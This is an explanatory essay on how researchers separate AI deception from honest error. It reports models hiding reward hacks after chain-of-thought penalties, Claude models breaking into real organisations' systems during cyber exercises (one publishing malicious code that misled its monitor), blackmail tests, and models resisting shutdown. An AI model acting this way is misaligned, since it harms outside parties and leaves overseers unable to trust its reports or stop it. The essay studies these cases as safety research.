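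Some behavioural tendencies may not correspond to anything inside the system. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these moves, although the program may have no component for them and may find each one through a fresh search. Carelessness with other people's files might likewise be a real pattern in an agent's behaviour that no probe could detect.

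The most readable internal evidence is the chain of thought, the text in which many models reason before they act. The company could learn a great deal from a note such as "the log shows no other copy, but the disk is nearly full." In November 2025, Smith and colleagues judged it reasonable to use such text to identify deception in the models of the time, because those models struggled to carry out complicated deception without writing it down. But models do not always write down what influences them, and more capable ones may not need to write as much.

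### When the goal and the belief are both unknown

Smith and colleagues wanted to test methods for detecting when an AI model is deceiving someone. They needed clear examples of models being honest and strategically deceptive, and concluded that researchers did not yet have them. A model deceives strategically only if it tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve some result. Labeling an answer as deceptive therefore means making a claim about both the model's beliefs and its goals, and an observer who knows neither can explain the same false statement in several ways.

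Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be exploiting its owner's beliefs, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, the simpler explanation is more likely. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned to respond to the name without aiming to mislead her.

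An apparent lie may also be a performance. MASK, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie. In one scenario, the model guards a secret facility and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but surrounded the answer with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK counts the answer as dishonest because it contradicts facts in the prompt, but Gemini may have taken the prompt as an invitation to write fiction. Most of the models that Smith and colleagues asked judged the MASK prompts much less likely to occur in real use than a control set of genuine prompts.

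Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying so and was very hard to persuade otherwise. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling a model that it could stop role-playing almost always made it drop the character. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen, which suggests that it was not just obeying the prompt. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed its belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest error.

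A wrong answer can be deliberate without being deceptive. A user gave Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, a multiple-choice question, said the right answer would help him build a weapon, and required a single-letter reply. The model often gave a wrong letter, then told him it had done so to obstruct him. A benchmark that checks only whether the model misses a question it could otherwise answer would count this as a lie.

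Researchers could try to avoid these problems by creating the belief themselves, training a model on many documents they have written that treat a false claim as true. A company could use this method to produce an agent that really was mistaken about its folders, then examine its internal activity. However, Slocum and colleagues found in 2025 that the method does not always implant the belief, and that implausible claims are harder to implant. The company would still face the original problem of checking what its agent believed.

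Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may be easier to interpret than chatbots because agents act as well as talk. When a chatbot contradicts itself, it may be unclear which statement reflects its belief. If an agent tells its user that a folder is a duplicate but makes a backup before deleting it, the backup is better evidence of doubt than a contradictory statement would be.

### Training that spoils the written evidence

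Developers who see a model planning to cheat in its chain of thought may want to penalise it for doing so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning reward through a shortcut the developers did not intend) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly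 quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on its reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

Suppose a programmer finds that a model's code passes every test but does not work. If the model wrote in its reasoning that it would copy the expected answers into the code, the shortcut was deliberate. Without such a statement, the same code might be an honest mistake. The training therefore made deliberate shortcuts look more like mistakes, and a company that judged by the reasoning alone would have thought the model was improving.

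The result does not show that the model learned to hide anything, because the penalty may only have made certain words rarer. That would be closer to the dog's whining than to a plan. Models also differ in how well they control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when it came out because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

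### Models that took real systems for simulated ones

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises. It later found a fourth incident. In each exercise, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

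The first report attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and said Claude seemed to have believed the real targets were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew this account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

On the false-belief reading, the models wanted to finish an assigned exercise and thought nobody could be hurt. On the reckless reading, they had good evidence that the outsiders were real but carried on because they cared much more about finishing than about avoiding harm to outsiders. These resemble the mistaken and careless readings of the folder. Neither involves malice, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to conceal anything.

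#### Claude Mythos 5

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning supports the explanation that it wrongly believed it was in a simulation. It treated what it saw as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions, didn't address whether it was real in 27%, and clearly identified something as real only three times. It also had some reason to expect a simulation. Its instructions described one, and Anthropic notes that its models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so many of their training environments are simulated.

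Anthropic then showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The original model could evidently have recognised the signs. But the comparison overstates the evidence of bias, because the fresh copies had not read that the exercise was simulated and were asked directly whether the evidence came from real systems. An unbiased agent that began almost sure it was in a simulation could also have explained away each sign on its own, though this becomes less plausible as the signs accumulate. If the agent began with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each sign was twice as likely in the real world, ten independent signs would bring the odds to about even. The agent could reasonably have remained almost sure only if the signs were not independent, for example because one very elaborate simulation would have produced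 them all.

The way the model's answers changed over time is harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. That fell to about 15% some 180 actions later, and to nearly zero when it published the software, even though evidence that the systems were real had kept accumulating. The figure rose again to around 30% or 40% after the system condensed the earlier part of the record to save space, which suggests that the model's own earlier text was sustaining its confidence. The model was also twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% against 13%) when it was told that its answer would stay private.

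The most informative experiments changed the evidence in the record and reran the models from that point.

| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real | Continued about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Always abandoned its original route |
| Internal research model | No change | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns |
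| Internal research model | Made the real company look fictitious | Never stopped |
| Internal research model | Inserted "this is real" into its reasoning | Always stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the company was real | Acted against it in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Acted against it in 23% of reruns, mostly just by reading |
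| Opus 4.7 | Added an instruction forbidding access | Never acted against it |

Mythos 5 stopped when it received a plain statement of the truth, which seems to support the false-belief reading. However, proof that a folder is the only copy stops the careless agent as well as the mistaken one. The result shows that Mythos 5 did not want to harm real systems, but it does not show how much risk of harm it would accept. (In 22% of these reruns it went looking for a simulated route instead, which also fits an agent that wanted to avoid real targets.)

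The weaker signs that the target is real are a better test of how much a model cares about outsiders, because a model that cared a lot should stop well before it is certain. In reruns at one point in the record, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real about 11% of the time without these signs and 88% of the time with them, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. Anthropic treats this as evidence of recklessness.

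A rough calculation shows that this conclusion depends on how likely the model thought it was that the target was real. Suppose the model values finishing the exercise at G, counts harming a real outsider as a loss of L, and assigns probability c to the target being real. It carries on when G is greater than c × L. It stops when c is 1, so L must be greater than G. In one exchange it put c at 5% and carried on, which requires only that L be less than 20 times G. If the added signs had raised c to 50% and it still carried on, L would have to be less than twice G, and most people would call that reckless. But a model can write that a target "might be real" while assigning that a much lower probability. When Anthropic asked the rerun models whether they might be affecting real systems, they acknowledged it in 17% of cases with the added signs and 10% without them, and the error bars overlapped.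 The signs may have changed what the model wrote more than what it believed, as with the stubborn agent in the stated-probability experiment.

The questioning gives some support to the reckless reading. When the model admitted a chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In the exchange just mentioned, it called its figure of 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%, although the only thing that had happened in between was that someone had pointed out what the figure implied about its conduct.

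Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, using a tool that describes it in a paragraph of text. Anthropic checked 234 actions in which the model called its surroundings simulated, and in 44 of them the description indicated that the surroundings were real. A second tool found activity linked to words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions when the model was asserting that it was in a simulation, compared with 8.2% in a control. Both results suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down. But Anthropic calls this evidence weak, because the first tool's descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, and a model can represent signs that its surroundings are real without believing that they are.

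The incident also shows that a model's own account can mislead a monitor. An automated monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

#### The other models

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, fits the false-belief reading better. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, concluded that it was in a sealed replica, and stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. The reruns in the table show that its behaviour depended on what it believed was real, but also that it stopped partly by luck. It too read the evidence selectively. It treated 31% of its test findings as signs that the internet was real, while a separate copy that saw each finding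 alone treated 66% that way. Unlike Mythos 5, it admitted at least some bias whenever Anthropic asked.

When Anthropic explicitly allowed the research model to abandon an impossible exercise without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of finding that its original target had gone, so it was not determined to finish regardless of the consequences. When it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet, it never attacked the real systems, but it always started looking for simulated systems. Anthropic infers that a model that wants to finish and has no way to quit is liable to mistake a real target for a simulated one.

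Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew that its target was a real company, which had nearly the same name as the fictional one, but assumed that the organisers had included the company in the exercise. In the reruns shown in the table, more evidence that the company was real made no difference, but evidence that the model had no permission made a large one. The belief that mattered was therefore the one about authorisation.

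Opus 4.7 may still have been careless. It questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns, yet when Anthropic asked who had authorised its actions, it conceded every time that they were not permitted. If one obvious question can correct an agent's false belief, this suggests that the agent had little interest in the answer. It might also mean that the question never occurred to the agent, which would be a failure of attention.

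In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to give up. A fault in the test software kept it from stopping, and it tried to stop seven more times before the run ended. It hardly ever considered that the systems it reached might belong to outsiders. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others and finds it less worrying, largely because the model tried to stop.

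#### When a goal produces a belief

Anthropic concluded that the models showed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing. It classes both as misalignment rather than honest error. It also arranged for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. Anthropic reports that its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

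If this diagnosis is right, neither reading fits the incidents neatly. The methods described earlier for jointly inferring beliefs and goals assume that an agent's beliefs depend on what it has seen and not on what it wants. But if a model concludes it is in a simulation because it wants to continue, its goal has produced a false belief, which it may sincerely hold. Better evidence is then less likely to correct the belief than it would be to correct an ordinary mistake, because the model will explain much of it away. One could still object that biased reasoning is a fault in the planner, and that a model might have it while wanting nothing bad. But Armstrong's point implies that the observer could not determine by further inspection whether to classify the bias as an error or as part of the model's values.

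There is some evidence that the desire to continue affected what Mythos 5 did. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were part of the exercise, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns had followed. It had the same information in both cases. A wish to finish could explain the difference, but so could a tendency to continue the pattern of the recent text, which is more like a habit than a goal.

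Anthropic also built simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model indicated that it thought some part of the situation was fake, and this time it was right. The runs therefore show that the newer models were less willing to do such things in what they took to be a simulation, but not whether they would mistake a real system for a simulated one.

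Google's Gemini models show a similar pattern. Google DeepMind examined three sets of tests, including one in which a model can avoid deletion by blackmailing an executive. Gemini behaved better than usual when it reasoned that it was in a safety test or a trap, and worse than usual when it reasoned that it was solving a puzzle or playing a part in a simulation.

Google DeepMind doubts that this was motivated reasoning. Such tests usually judge a model by its actions, so a model that wanted to pass would gain nothing by writing down an excuse and then misbehaving. This is a good argument against the suggestion that Gemini was trying to fool its examiners, but it doesn't rule out the kind of bias Anthropic describes, in which the excuse serves only to let the model carry on. Google DeepMind acknowledges having no direct evidence that Gemini's view of the situation caused its behaviour. It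 found one model that recognised "a classic AI ethics test" and falsified the data anyway, while expressing delight at how clever the puzzle was.

### An instruction that needed clarifying

In another case, better instructions removed the bad behaviour completely. Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, found that some models interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut them down mid-task, as if they wanted to survive. Google DeepMind read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same setting and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. With an explicit instruction in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini stopped resisting.

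Gemini may also have misunderstood the situation. Rajamanoharan, who worked on the investigation, says the model often thought it was facing a puzzle or test, and wondered whether getting past the shutdown notice was the real problem it had to solve.

The experiment rules out a desire to survive that is strong enough to override a clear instruction, but not a weaker one. Suppose a model values obeying the user's priorities at 10 and staying switched on at 3. If an unclear prompt leads it to assign a probability of 0.2 to the user putting the shutdown first, it expects 0.2 × 10 = 2 from complying, which is less than 3, so it resists. Once the prompt is clear, it expects 10 and complies. A model that doesn't value survival but values finishing its task at 3 would behave the same way. The tested model's reasoning favours the second explanation, but the change in its behaviour fits both. An observer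 could distinguish them by announcing a shutdown when no task is left to finish, since only a model that wants to stay switched on would then have a reason to resist.

The result for Gemini may not carry over to other models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Palisade's later paper, reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. How often the models resisted depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was, but some resisted even when the instruction was explicit. They obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Moving a sentence does not make it clearer, so a misunderstanding of the words cannot be the whole explanation. The models may have been unsure whose instructions took priority, which is a mistaken belief,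 or they may have given less weight to the developer's, which is closer to a preference.
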